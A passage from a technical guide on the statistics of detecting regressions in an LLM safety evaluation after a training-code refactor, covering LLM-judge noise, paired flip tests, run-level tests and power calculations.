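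Suppose an answer passes with probability p each time the judge grades it. As with repeated generation, its grade has variance p(1 − p), which is half the probability that two gradings differ. If two gradings differ on 10% of answers, the average variance per answer is 0.05. Over 500 prompts, the judge's inconsistency alone gives the score a standard deviation of √(0.05/500), or 1.0 point, and the difference between two arms a standard deviation of 1.4 points. This could account for part of a three-point drop but would rarely produce all of it.

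Most of the inconsistency comes from a minority of tasks. In Yagubyan's main experiment, an average of 13.6% of votes differed from the judge's most common verdict on the same task, but the median task had 4% for one judge and 6% for the other. The worst task had 56%, which is possible because the judge could also declare a tie. Yagubyan deliberately chose pairs of answers that were close in quality, so these figures are higher than a team should expect when the answers clearly differ.

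Yagubyan also shuffled the order of the two answers between votes, so the input wasn't identical. At temperature zero, 2.8% of one judge's votes and 7.9% of the other's went against the majority. Yagubyan attributes this to rounding and batching on the provider's servers, but answer order may explain some of it. A judge that always picked the first answer would split its votes about evenly, and one task did show such a split. Answer order doesn't affect a safety judge that grades one answer at a time.

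Haldar and Hockenmaier argue against switching sampling off because it lowered the judges' accuracy on SummaC. The evidence is weak, because for all three judges the fall was no larger than the standard deviation between ordinary runs. Qwen3's accuracy, for example, fell from 79.4% to 79.2%. Taking the majority of three sampled verdicts raised accuracy by 1.2 to 2.5 points.

Repeated votes make a judge more consistent, but they don't correct mistakes it makes consistently. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) reports that Qwen3-1.7B chose the better answer in 46.3% of the pairs in LLMBar, a deliberately tricky benchmark, with one vote per pair and in 48.2% with five. The correlation between the errors of repeated votes was at least 0.94 for the Qwen3 judges, so the extra votes mostly repeated the same mistakes.

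### Which answers do judges disagree about?

The most detailed breakdown for a safety test comes from Solomon Messing's *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*. Messing used 141 items from the public benchmark AILuminate, each a prompt and a model's answer. Three judge models each labelled every item safe or unsafe eight times for every combination of five instruction wordings and three temperatures, giving 360 verdicts per item and 50,760 in total.

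Disagreement between judges about particular items made up 43.9% of the variance in a single verdict. Prompt wording and temperature each accounted for less than 5%. The table shows the breakdown under two statistical models. It leaves out the average effects of judge and temperature, so its first figure is slightly higher than 43.9%.

| Source of variation | Linear model | Log-odds model |
|---|---|---|
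| Judges disagreeing about particular items | 44.2% | 87.0% |
| Repeats of the same grading, and anything unexplained | 28.5% | 1.8% |
| Differences between items in one hazard category | 17.9% | 7.2% |
| Differences between hazard categories | 4.2% | 0.0% |
| Prompt wording changing verdicts on particular items | 4.0% | 2.8% |
| Everything else | 1.2% | 1.2% |

A few borderline items can produce the 44% share in the first row. The overall safe rate was 94.2%, so the judges must have agreed on most items, and those items add almost nothing to the variance. A yes-or-no verdict with that average has a variance of 0.942 × 0.058, or 0.055, and 44% of this is 0.024. Suppose one of the three judges always dissents on ten of the 141 items, and all three agree on the rest. The variance among the three verdicts is 1/3 for each of the ten, and the average over all items is (10/141) × 1/3, which is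 also 0.024. Replacing one judge with another would then change only a few verdicts, on the same items every time.

Messing's finding that prompt wording has a small effect seems to conflict with Yagubyan's result, where rewording changed a quarter of the majority verdicts. The items may explain the difference, since Yagubyan's pairs were nearly all close calls and few of Messing's items can have been. Messing also warns that paraphrases written by a language model may resemble each other more than instructions written by different people, which would make wording look less important than it is. Messing's figure doesn't cover changes to the definition of "unsafe" in a judge prompt, because those go beyond paraphrasing.

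Messing points out that the linear model treats a verdict as an ordinary number, which works less well when the safe rate is outside roughly 30% to 70%. For rates near 0% or 100%, Messing recommends checking the result with a model that uses log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). On that scale, a step from 98% to 99% is about as large as one from 50% to 67%, because both roughly double the odds. Small differences between judges near 100% therefore count for much more, and the share of item-level disagreement rises from 44% to 87%.

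Item-level disagreement is the largest component in both models, so that finding is fairly reliable, but its size depends on the scale. The fall in the second row means less than it seems to, because the log-odds model sets the random part of each verdict by convention instead of estimating it. The simulations Messing used to test the method also left out safe rates above 90%. A team that reports pass rates will find the linear figures easier to use, but it shouldn't apply the 44% to a test with a very different pass rate.

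The gap between 43.9% and 44.2% implies that the average effects of judge and temperature made up about 0.7% of the variance (0.055). Though small, this share corresponds to a standard deviation of about two points in the safe rate, and adding prompts doesn't reduce it.

### Rotating judges to remove severity

Zhu and colleagues studied severity in more detail on MT-Bench, where each answer got a grade from 1 to 10, and on MindEval, where a model supports a simulated patient through ten turns of conversation and gets a grade from 1 to 5. The same five models wrote and graded the answers. The ranges below are across those five models, in squared grade points.

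| Variance component | MT-Bench | MindEval |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario | 0.39–1.53 | 0.005–0.034 |
| Generation | 0.00–0.27 | 0.002–0.100 |
| Judge severity | 0.34–0.95 | 0.13–0.52 |
| Residual | 0.56–1.49 | 0.06–0.21 |

On MT-Bench, judge severity often contributes less to the variance of a single grade than the scenario and residual components do. But when one judge grades one answer per question, severity accounts for more than 94% of the variance of the benchmark score. The other components are averaged over 80 questions, so a scenario component of 0.39 adds only 0.005 to the variance of the score. Averaging doesn't reduce the contribution from severity, because a single judge's severity shifts all 80 grades in the same direction.

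CyclicJudge rotates the judges across prompts. With five judges and 500 prompts, the team would shuffle the prompts so that no judge gets all the questions on one topic, then assign 100 to each judge. The judges' offsets from the panel's average then cancel. Rotation takes the same number of judge calls as using one judge, so it costs no more if the judges are similarly priced.

Suppose a team can afford five judge calls for each of n scenarios. With σ²(β) for generation, σ²(γ) for severity and σ²(ε) for the residual, the variance left after setting aside the scenarios is

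- five new answers, each with a randomly chosen judge: (σ²(β) + σ²(γ) + σ²(ε)) / 5n
- one answer graded by all five judges: (5σ²(β) + σ²(ε)) / 5n
- five new answers with the judges in rotation: (σ²(β) + σ²(ε)) / 5n

For Qwen 2.5 7B on MT-Bench, the numerators are 2.70, 2.82 and 1.75, so rotation reduces the variance by 35% compared with random judges. Across the five models, the reduction ranges from 27% to 40%. Rotation also made rankings more stable. With the same number of calls, the top-ranked model differed from the full panel's in 51% of simulated evaluations with a single judge, compared with 20% with rotation.

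Rotation cancels only each judge's average offset, so a bias that all five judges share remains in the score. For a refactor, the team can more simply avoid differences in offset by using the same judge for both arms. A team that does rotate should assign judges by prompt, so that the same judge grades both arms' answers to each prompt.

### When the judge is updated

Using the same judge for both models doesn't help if the judge changed between the 86% and 83% scores. Yang and colleagues tested a similar case by keeping the answers fixed and replacing the judge with its successor, though they compared named releases, not the silent updates that a hosted service might make. They tested four releases of the MiniMax M2 series on three sets of pairwise comparisons. Accuracy against the benchmarks' labels changed by at most 2.2 points from one release to the next, and none of the nine differences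 was statistically significant.

Two judges with similar accuracy can produce different scores. Suppose the old judge wrongly passes 25 unsafe answers out of 500, the new judge wrongly fails 25 safe ones, and neither makes any other errors. Both are 95% accurate, but switching to the new judge lowers the pass rate by ten points. This is an extreme case, but a small shift in the same direction could produce the three-point drop. Regrading the saved answers will reveal such a shift, but a benchmark score for the new judge won't.

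Changes to the script that reads the judge's replies can also affect the score. In one of Yang and colleagues' experiments, pairs of judges debated before giving a final verdict, and accuracy rose by as much as 31.7 points. But the script counted any unreadable first verdict as a vote for answer A and didn't save the raw replies, so Yang and colleagues can't tell how much of the gain came from the debate. In a safety test, a refactored script might start counting unreadable verdicts as failures. If 15 of the 500 replies were unreadable and those answers had previously passed, this change alone would lower the score from 86% to 83%.

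### What a shared judge cancels

When one judge grades both arms, some of its effects disappear from the difference and others don't. The verdict of judge j on the answer that arm a gives to prompt i can be written as

Yₐᵢⱼ = Tₐᵢ + Jⱼ + Pᵢⱼ + Aₐᵢⱼ + ε

T is the average verdict that a large panel of judges would give the answer, and J is the judge's severity. P is the judge's extra leniency or strictness on that prompt, whatever the answer. A is its extra leniency or strictness towards that particular answer, and ε is inconsistency. J and P are the same in both arms, so after averaging over the prompts and subtracting, the difference is

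Ȳ(new) − Ȳ(old) = [T̄(new) − T̄(old)] + [Ā(new) − Ā(old)] + noise

Messing makes the same distinction for prompt wording. An overall shift in scores matters when a team compares a score with a fixed threshold, such as "at least 85% safe", but it cancels out when the team compares two models.

The remaining term, A, is harmless if it is unrelated to the code change, because it then averages out over many prompts. With Messing's figure of 0.024 per item, A adds a standard deviation of about 0.7 points to each arm's score over 500 prompts, the same as the interaction between checkpoint and judge in the worked example. The standard deviation it adds to the difference between the arms is about one point, or less if some of the disagreement is about prompts and so belongs to P.

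A judge can create a false regression if the new code changed the style of the answers and the judge reacts to that style. Suppose the refactor makes the model add a paragraph of explanation to 20% of its refusals. The refusals are as safe as before, but the judge mistakes the explanation for help with the request in 15% of those cases. The pass rate falls by three percentage points (0.20 × 0.15). More prompts or training runs would only make this false regression look more certain, because every checkpoint from the new code would add the same kind of explanation.

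Judges react to irrelevant text. Yang and colleagues added a fixed, harmless piece of padding to answers in LLMBar and measured a resulting bias of 0.547 for the smallest Qwen3 judge and about 0.13 for the stronger MiniMax judges. A team can run a similar test on its own data by adding the new style of explanation to the old arm's refusals and grading them again. If the pass rate falls, the judge is responding to the style. The change in style is still worth explaining, since a refactor shouldn't affect how a model writes, but it isn't evidence that the model has become less safe.

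In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) compared two popular safety judges, HarmBench's classifier and StrongREJECT's judge, on more than five million answers. They found that how much the judges disagree can vary widely between the models they grade. The share of attacks judged successful differed by up to 24% across models and up to 25% for specific attacks. The gap varied even among four models derived from the same Mistral 7B, two of which had additional defences against attacks. The researchers suggest that a new defence can lead a model to produce answers unlike any in a judge's training data, which changes the judge's error rate.

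A refactor normally changes answers far less than a new defence does, so the judge's errors should be more alike in the two arms. The exception is a refactor that breaks something. For example, if the model can no longer end its turn, its answer may run on into an invented conversation, and a judge trained on ordinary answers may score it too high or too low.

The judge's severity may not cancel completely either. On MT-Bench, Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded GPT-5.2's answers 0.23 points below the panel average and Qwen 2.5 7B's answers 1.14 points below it. With Claude as the only judge, the gap between those two models would be about 0.9 points wider than with the panel. Two checkpoints from one recipe are much more alike, so the difference in severity should be smaller, but the team can't assume it is zero.

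### Grading both arms together

For a regression check, the team should save every answer and grade both arms again with one fixed judge. With an open-weight judge, it can store the weights, the prompt and the engine version. With a hosted judge, it can request a dated version where the provider offers one. The provider may later withdraw that version, but the team can then send the old arm's saved answers to the replacement. Suppose the old answers scored 86% some months ago and today's judge passes 84% of them. Two points of the apparent three-point drop then come from the judge, and only one is left to explain. If nobody saved the old answers, the team has to generate new ones from the old checkpoint, which brings back the randomness of generation.

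The team should shuffle the 1,000 answers from both arms into one batch and remove anything that identifies the arm, such as model names in the metadata. An update or a change in server load during grading would then affect both arms about equally, whereas it could affect only one if they were graded at different times. If the judge compares answers in pairs, the team should present each pair in both orders. Even MiniMax-M2.7, one of the stronger judges in Yang and colleagues' study, changed 14.7% of its verdicts when they swapped the answers. Yang and colleagues also recommend saving the judge's raw replies and recording whether the script could read each one. The team can then check whether unreadable replies are more common in one arm.

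Finally, somebody should read some of the answers. Beyer and colleagues suggest checking about 100 by hand whenever a new attack or defence might confuse a judge. For a refactor, the flips are the best place to start, because they account for the whole difference between the two scores. Suppose the new checkpoint fails 40 prompts that the old one passed, and passes 25 that the old one failed. That is 65 flips and a net loss of 15 prompts, or three points. A reader who doesn't know which checkpoint wrote which answer goes through all 65 pairs and decides that 15 of the 40 new failures are safe refusals with a longer explanation, and that the old checkpoint's answer was already safe in one of the 25 new passes. The corrected count is 25 losses and 24 gains, a net loss of one prompt.

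A reader who checks only the flips can miss a real regression, because a judge that overlooks a new kind of harmful answer will pass it in the new arm, and the verdict won't flip. The reader should also check a random sample of prompts where the verdicts agree. If the judge is wrong on 5% of those prompts, a sample of 50 has a 92% chance of including at least one error.

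## Which statistical test fits which question?

Once one judge has graded both arms, the team has a list of flips to test. A test that counts items can show that one checkpoint is worse than another, but the team needs a test that counts training runs to show that the new code produces worse checkpoints.

### Counting flips

Suppose the regraded scores are still 86% and 83%, with 40 prompts lost and 25 gained:

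| | New checkpoint passes | New checkpoint fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old checkpoint passes | 390 | 40 |
| Old checkpoint fails | 25 | 45 |

Only the flips carry information about which checkpoint is better. If the checkpoints were equally good, each of the 65 flips would be as likely to be a gain as a loss, like a coin toss. The psychologist Quinn McNemar built a test on this idea in 1947. An exact, one-sided version comes from Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*. With b losses and c gains, the p-value is the probability of at least b heads in b + c tosses:

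p = Σₖ₌ᵦ C(b + c, k) / 2ᵇ⁺ᶜ, with k running from b to b + c

For 40 losses out of 65 flips, p is about 0.04. Treating the two scores as independent gives a standard error of 2.3 points and a one-sided p-value of about 0.10, half of the two-sided 0.19 calculated at the start. That standard error is too large because two unrelated checkpoints with these pass rates would disagree on about 131 prompts, twice the actual number. The paired standard error is √(flip rate / n), or √(0.13/500), which is 1.6 points.

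A one-sided test is legitimate here if the team decided before seeing the scores to look only for drops. A two-sided test gives a p-value of 0.08. The result also depends on the verdicts being right. With the 25 losses and 24 gains left after the hypothetical blind review described earlier, the p-value is 0.5.

When only the total score survives from the old verdicts, the standard error of a single model's score can serve as an estimate of the paired standard error. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many pairs of models and found that the two are usually close. In the running case, this shortcut gives 1.6 points, the same as the estimate from the flips. Wang's data all come from tests with right and wrong answers, so we don't know whether the shortcut works for safety tests.

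If each prompt has several answers, the team should average them into one score per prompt before testing. Kübler and colleagues show that in the extreme case where every repeat gives identical answers, counting the repeats as new items multiplies b and c and pushes the p-value towards zero without adding any information. For averaged scores they use a permutation test, which randomly reverses the sign of each prompt's difference many times and counts how often the resulting average is at least as bad as the observed average.

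### How small a drop can the flip test find?

Kübler and colleagues developed their test to check whether cheaper ways of running a model make it worse. They compared 17 variants with their originals on up to six benchmarks, with 25,282 questions in total for most models. These are four of the comparisons, with Llama models of 8 and 70 billion parameters:

| Change | Losses | Gains | Fall in score (points) | p |
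|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, same command run again | 163 | 168 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| 8B, model compressed to 8-bit numbers | 1,095 | 1,106 | −0.04 | 0.60 |
| 8B, attention and its cache in 8-bit numbers | 1,241 | 1,042 | 0.79 | 0.00002 |
| 70B, attention and its cache in 8-bit numbers | 453 | 395 | 0.29 | 0.025 |

The middle two rows have almost the same number of flips, but the losses and gains balance in only one of them. A rule that flags a change when more than 5% of items flip would have flagged both. Four changes that should have been harmless (a rerun, another engine, fewer GPUs and older GPUs) flipped 1.3% to 2.8% of the answers, and the test flagged none of them.

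The last row shows the paper's headline result, a 0.3-point drop reported as significant. A p-value of 0.025 is weak evidence when it comes from one of 17 comparisons. But the same change clearly hurt the smaller model, which makes a small real loss more believable.

The paper offers three ways to combine benchmarks:

- The pooled test adds up the flips from every benchmark and runs one test. It has the most power when the whole model gets slightly worse.
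- The max-drop test takes the benchmark with the largest drop relative to its noise, and simulates how large the worst drop would be by chance. It works best when only one benchmark suffers.
- Fisher's method adds up the logarithms of the separate p-values, as −2 Σ ln pₜ, and compares the sum with a chi-squared distribution. Its power was between the other two in simulations.

The pooled test, the max-drop test and Fisher's method can disagree. One compressed 8B model scored 0.11 points lower overall, and the pooled test gave a p-value of 0.21. But on GPQA, a set of science questions, the model lost 17 correct answers and gained 4, so the max-drop test and Fisher's method both gave p-values of about 0.01. Kübler and colleagues raise an alarm if any of the three p-values is below 0.05. In theory, this rule could raise false alarms up to 15% of the time, although the rate was usually lower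 in their simulations.

They also suggest dropping items that rarely flip. On one large benchmark, they removed questions that the original model always got right or always got wrong in ten slightly randomised runs. This almost halved the test and kept 86% to 89% of the flips. Dropping these questions is risky for a refactor, because a bug that cuts off long conversations could make the model fail prompts it always passed before, which this method removes.

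Nearly every one of these comparisons used weights from a single training run and changed only how they were run. The flip test suits that situation well, and a team can use it to check an upgrade of its inference engine. Retraining is a different situation because it produces new weights.

### Why 500 prompts are not 500 experiments

The flip test's p-value of 0.04 is evidence that the new checkpoint is weaker on prompts like these, but not that the refactor caused the weakness, because one lucky or unlucky seed can affect many prompts at once.

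Treating those prompts as separate evidence about the code is a mistake called pseudoreplication. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) illustrates it with a network simulation in which a million data packets pass through one run with one seed, so all the packets are observations of a single experiment. The guide recommends counting units at the level where the experiment draws new random conditions. For a training recipe, that unit is the run.

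The variance components from the worked gauge example show how much the mistake raises the false positive rate. With 65 flips, a net loss of 15 prompts, or three points, is significant under the test. But in that example the difference between two runs of identical code has a standard deviation of 3.3 points, so a drop of at least three points would occur by chance about 18% of the time. The test would flag a harmless refactor as a regression that often, instead of 5% of the time.

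Adding prompts increases the false-alarm rate. With 5,000 prompts and the same flip rate, the paired standard error falls to 0.5 points, so a drop of just over 0.8 points becomes significant. But the run-to-run variation hardly shrinks, so the false-alarm rate rises to nearly 40%.

Results from Chang and colleagues show the same thing in real models. Four of their models share a base model, training code and data, and differ only in the order of the alignment examples. They failed to refuse 46.9%, 47.5%, 47.9% and 51.2% of the same 3,212 harmful requests. With 20 answers per request and the usual level of agreement between such models, the standard error of a paired difference is about 0.23 percentage points. A test over requests would therefore find a significant difference in at least five of the six pairs, although all four models used the same code.

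This caused the false alarm rates of 11% to 34% that Reimers and Gurevych found between identical networks. The rate varies with the benchmark. When Wang compared pairs of training seeds, one question-answering test gave statistically significant differences more often than expected by chance, and HellaSwag gave them less often. Wang therefore advises checking each benchmark instead of adopting seed variation as the general standard. That makes sense for comparing finished models, but for a refactor the right comparison is still the variation between training runs, even on a benchmark where that variation is small.

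*HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026) found the error in its own results. With one seed, increasing the training set from 2,000 to 2,348 examples had improved the result by ten test items in 1,000, with a 95% interval from one to 20. With three new seeds, the averages for all four training-set sizes were within one item of each other. In *Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali* (2026), paired tests over items distinguished several of the models on the main measure of text overlap, but intervals based on three seeds distinguished none.

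### Tests that count runs

With one run per arm and no earlier runs, no statistical test can validly answer the code question. Indirect estimates of run-to-run variation are a poor substitute for repeated runs. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026) first trained 16 configurations once each and estimated the noise from the spread of the effects, assuming that most effects were zero. Repeated runs later gave a noise estimate about a third as large.

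A team that has retrained the old code several times can test a single new run. If the r old runs have mean ȳ and standard deviation s, the statistic is

t = (ȳ − new score) / (s√(1 + 1/r))

with r − 1 degrees of freedom. The five old runs imagined at the start scored 83, 84, 85, 86 and 87%. A new run at 83% gives t = 1.15 and a p-value of about 0.16. It would have to score below about 81.3% to be significant. The calculation assumes that the new code has the same run-to-run variation as the old, which one run can't confirm.

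With several runs of each version, the simplest choice is Welch's t-test. The team reduces each run to one score and calculates

t = (ȳ_old − ȳ_new) / √(s²_old/r_old + s²_new/r_new)

Welch's t-test, unlike the ordinary t-test, allows the two arms to have different spreads. Suppose five runs of the new code score 80, 82, 83, 83 and 85%, and we compare them with the same five old runs. The new runs average 82.6% and the old runs 85.0%. The standard error of the difference is 1.08 points, so t is 2.2 with about eight degrees of freedom, and the one-sided p-value is about 0.03. This is evidence that the refactor lowered the score, even though the 2.4-point drop is smaller than the three-point drop that was inconclusive with one run per arm.

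Welch's test assumes that run scores are roughly normally distributed, and five runs are too few to check this. A permutation test avoids that assumption. If the refactor changed nothing, the labels "old" and "new" are arbitrary, so the team lists every way to split the ten scores into two groups of five. In 11 of the 252 splits, the group labelled "new" has an average at least as low as that of the actual new runs, so p = 11/252, or about 0.04.

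The number of possible splits limits how small this p-value can be:

| Runs per arm | Possible splits | Smallest one-sided p |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 70 | 0.014 |
| 5 | 252 | 0.004 |
| 6 | 924 | 0.001 |

With three runs per arm, a permutation test can never give a p-value below 0.05, even if every new run is far worse than every old one. Welch's test can go lower, but with three runs its small p-values depend on the assumption that scores are normally distributed. The two tests also check slightly different things. Welch's test compares the average scores, while the permutation test checks whether both sets of scores could come from the same distribution. A refactor that changed only the spread of the scores would also make the distributions differ, and with unequal numbers of runs, the permutation test could then falsely indicate a change in the average.

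A mixed model uses the individual verdicts while still treating the run as the unit. It extends the nested model from the gauge study with a term for the prompt:

Y = μ + V(version) + C(run within version) + P(prompt) + interactions + ε

Runs are still nested in versions, and prompts are crossed with everything. The term C is essential. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) describes a model with questions as random effects but no term for runs. That model is suitable for ranking finished models, but applying it to two retrained checkpoints would repeat the pseudoreplication. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) includes the run in its cost analysis, treating several checkpoints from one run as repeated measurements of that run.

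If every run answers every prompt once and the team cares only about those prompts, the mixed model gives the same answer as an ordinary t-test on the run scores. The mixed model is worth using when some answers are missing, when runs have different numbers of answers, or when the team wants to generalise to other prompts. It can also go wrong in ways a newcomer would not notice. With few runs, the software may estimate the variance of C as zero, which reduces the analysis to a test over items. Some programs also calculate p-values as if thousands of verdicts meant thousands of degrees of freedom. With five runs per arm there are only eight, and a small-sample correction such as Kenward–Roger accounts for this.

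Another option is to resample runs and prompts together. *The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021) pretrained the language model BERT 25 times and compared two ways of reducing its gender bias. One method's bias score was lower by 0.064. Resampling only the seeds gave a p-value of 0.005 and resampling only the test examples gave 0.053, but resampling both gave 0.132. Leaving out either source of variation made the result look more certain than it was. This method needs a fair number of runs, because resampling understates the standard deviation by about 11% with five runs and about 18% with three.

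### When a run collapses

All of these tests compare averages, and they work badly when one run fails outright. Suppose the old runs score 85, 86, 86, 86 and 87%, and the new ones 85, 86, 86, 87 and 66%. The new average is four points lower, but Welch's test gives t = 1.0 and a p-value of about 0.19, and the permutation test gives a p-value of 0.34. A deeper collapse would not be easier to detect with Welch's test. If one run in an otherwise steady arm of r runs falls by D points, the average falls by D/r, but the standard error also rises to about D/r, so t stays near 1.

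The team should therefore compare how often runs collapse as well as the average score. It should define a collapse in advance, for example as a score more than ten points below the old median. Fisher's exact test (not Fisher's method of combining p-values) then gives the probability of such an uneven split between the arms by chance. One collapse in five new runs against none in five old ones gives p = 0.5. Three against none gives 0.08, and it takes four against none to fall below 0.05, at 0.02. With so few runs, the test can detect only a very large increase in the collapse rate, so a single collapse is a reason to read the training logs but doesn't establish a regression.

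Researchers often report failed runs separately. *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) averages the two seeds that trained successfully in one of its settings and states that the third diverged. This keeps the average meaningful while still showing readers the failure. Dropping the failed run without mentioning it would be a serious error in a regression check, because the refactor may have caused the failure.

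One seed can dominate an average even without a collapse. In one experiment in *Information Limits of Replay-Free Recurrent State Migration* (2026), one of five seeds contributed 95.7% of the total error. Plotting the individual runs makes this obvious.

### Pairing the runs

Pairing removed much of the noise from the comparison of prompts, and it can do the same for runs. If two paired runs each have variance σ² and their correlation is ρ, their difference has variance 2σ²(1 − ρ).

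The most reliable way to create that correlation is to start both arms from the same earlier checkpoint. Suppose the refactor affects only the DPO code. The team trains five SFT checkpoints with different seeds, then runs old and new DPO from each one. A weak SFT run lowers both scores in its pair, so its effect mostly cancels when the team subtracts them. If SFT contributed 3 of the 4 squared points of checkpoint variance in the worked example, and its effect carried through DPO equally in both arms, the variance of one difference would fall from 11 to 5, and the standard deviation from 3.3 to 2.2 points. The team also needs only five SFT runs instead of ten. This method can't test code that runs before the split, so to test a refactor of the SFT code, the team has to start both arms from the base model.

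Sellam and colleagues show how much a paired comparison can help. The bias scores of their 25 original models ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7, depending on the pretraining seed. They then trained each model further on text with the pronouns swapped, and the average score fell from 0.42 to 0.26. Because they could compare each model with its own starting point, the p-value was 0.001 despite the wide range.

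Using the same seed number in both arms is much less reliable, because a refactor can change the order of the random draws, for example by shuffling the data one step earlier or starting an extra worker process. The team can check by logging which examples go into the first few hundred batches in each arm. If the batches differ, sharing the seed has no benefit. Even if they match, rounding differences can make the runs diverge.

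In reinforcement learning, the answers that the model generates also vary between runs, so paired runs can share them too. *Probe with Participation Trophies* compared two OLMo-2 checkpoints in 16 pairs of runs, training both on the same saved answers with the same rewards and starting adapters. A team could isolate the update step by training with old and new code on the same saved answers, but it would need a separate test for the code that generates the answers.

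For paired runs, the team applies a t-test to the differences, or a permutation test that reverses the sign of each difference. *Information Limits of Replay-Free Recurrent State Migration* used both to compare two methods on five models. One method was better on three models and worse on two, and the two-sided p-values were 0.48 and 0.75. Five pairs have 32 sign patterns, so the smallest possible one-sided p-value from the permutation test is 0.03. With four pairs, it is 0.06.

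Pairing reduces the test's power when the correlation between paired runs is weak. Five pairs give four degrees of freedom instead of eight, which raises the one-sided threshold for t from 1.86 to 2.13. Pairing is worthwhile when both arms start from the same SFT checkpoint, but usually not when they share only a seed number.

### Related prompts

The flip test assumes that the prompts are independent. Safety tests often break this assumption by including the same request in several wordings or languages. If the new checkpoint fails one version, it will probably fail the others, so five flips may provide little more evidence than one.

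The usual remedy in language-model evaluation comes from Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, which adapted clustered standard errors from the social sciences. For a paired comparison, let dᵢ be the difference between the two checkpoints on prompt i, and d̄ the average difference. The formula adds up the deviations within each group of related prompts before squaring them:

SE = (1/n) √( Σ_groups ( Σᵢ in group (dᵢ − d̄) )² )

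Deviations in a group add up and increase the standard error if they tend to have the same sign, but partly cancel and leave it close to the ordinary standard error if they are unrelated. For single scores, Miller found that clustering made the standard error 3.05 times as large on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, and 1.88 times as large on MGSM, which has the same maths problems in ten languages. On RACE-H, which has about three questions per passage, the factor was 1.10.

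Suppose the 500 prompts in the running example are 100 requests in five wordings each, and the differences within a request have a correlation of 0.5. The variance is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3 times as large, so the paired standard error rises from 1.6 to 2.8 points and the p-value from 0.04 to about 0.14. This removes most of the evidence that the new checkpoint is weaker, even before accounting for variation between training runs. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library that includes paired and clustered comparisons, so a team doesn't have to program them itself.

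*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) solves the same problem by resampling whole questions, with all their paraphrases. It also runs its analysis on two samples from the same model, where any difference it finds must be a false positive. A team can apply this check to the code question by comparing two runs of the old code. If the team's test over prompts often finds significant differences between them, that test is unsuitable for judging a refactor.

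### Twenty metrics at once

A training team usually tracks many scores, which may include refusals in several categories, wrongful refusals, win rates, maths and coding. If it tests 20 independent metrics at the 5% level and the refactor changed nothing, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

Real metrics are usually correlated, which tends to lower that figure but makes false alarms occur together. One unlucky seed can lower five safety scores at once, so those five drops are not independent evidence. Correlation also undermines Fisher's method for the code question, because the method assumes independent p-values and all the benchmarks test the same few checkpoints.

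Holm's correction keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%, even when the metrics are correlated. The team sorts its m p-values from smallest to largest. It compares the smallest with a limit of 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its limit. Suppose five metrics have p-values of 0.004, 0.012, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.20. The first two are below their limits of 0.01 and 0.0125. The third is above its limit of 0.017, so the team stops there and reports two drops. It would have reported four if it had tested each metric separately at 0.05.

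Correcting for multiple metrics makes regressions harder to detect when there are few runs. With 20 metrics, the smallest p-value has to be at most 0.0025, but a permutation test with five runs per arm can't go below 0.004, so the team could never report a regression, however bad the new code was. With three metrics, the threshold is 0.017, which five runs per arm can reach.

It therefore makes sense to choose a few primary metrics before the new runs finish, such as the unsafe rate, the rate of wrongful refusals and a preference win rate. Only these count towards the verdict on the refactor. The others can still help engineers find a fault, and if one drops sharply, the team can make it a primary metric in a fresh set of runs.

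Holm's correction doesn't fix a test that uses the wrong unit of analysis. *Minimal Superior Penalties* (2026) demonstrates this by deliberately treating 90 pairs of results as independent, which overstates the real sample size about tenfold. The p-value is 0.017, and it rises to 0.034 after Holm's correction for two comparisons, so the result still appears significant. The paper warns readers not to treat that table as evidence.

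## How many runs are enough, and when may a team say that nothing got worse?

Tests that treat each training run as one data point are suited to checking whether a code change made results worse, but with only a few runs they miss most regressions of the size that matters. If a team has a rough estimate of its run-to-run variation, it can calculate before training how many runs it needs.

### From noise to a number of runs

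Suppose each arm has n runs, and scores from the same code have a standard deviation of σ. The average of one arm then has a variance of σ²/n, and the difference between two arms has a standard error of σ√(2/n). A two-sided test at the 5% level reports a drop when the observed fall is more than 1.96 standard errors. If the true drop is Δ, the observed fall varies around Δ, and in 90% of experiments it is larger than Δ minus 1.28 standard errors. To find the drop 90% of the time, the team therefore needs Δ to be at least 1.96 + 1.28 standard errors. Solving for n gives

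n ≥ 2((z_α/2 + z_β)σ / Δ)²

where z_α/2 is 1.96 and z_β is 1.28.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos applied this formula to their Greek reasoning model, which had a standard deviation of 4.4 points. They would have needed about 11 runs per arm to confirm their largest effect, 6.3 points, and about 40 to confirm an effect of 3.2 points, but they didn't have the resources for either.

In the worked gauge example, one run's score has a variance of 4 + 0.5 + 1 = 5.5 when both arms share a judge, so σ is 2.35. Detecting a three-point drop takes 13 runs per arm. At Olmo 3's pace of about nine days per run, those 26 runs would occupy the cluster for almost eight months. A one-sided test needs 11 runs per arm, or 8 if the team also accepts 80% power.

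Turned round, the formula gives the minimum detectable drop, the smallest true fall that a planned comparison would find with a stated probability. The formula treats σ as known. A t-test has to estimate it from the same runs, which makes a large difference when there are few of them. These are the minimum detectable drops for the gauge example, in points, with a two-sided test and 90% power:

| Runs per arm | σ known | σ estimated (t-test) |
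|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6.2 | 8.4 |
| 5 | 4.8 | 5.5 |
| 8 | 3.8 | 4.1 |
| 13 | 3.0 | 3.1 |
| 20 | 2.4 | 2.5 |

With three runs per arm, a common choice in published work, a team would reliably detect a regression only if it took the pass rate from 86% to below 78%.

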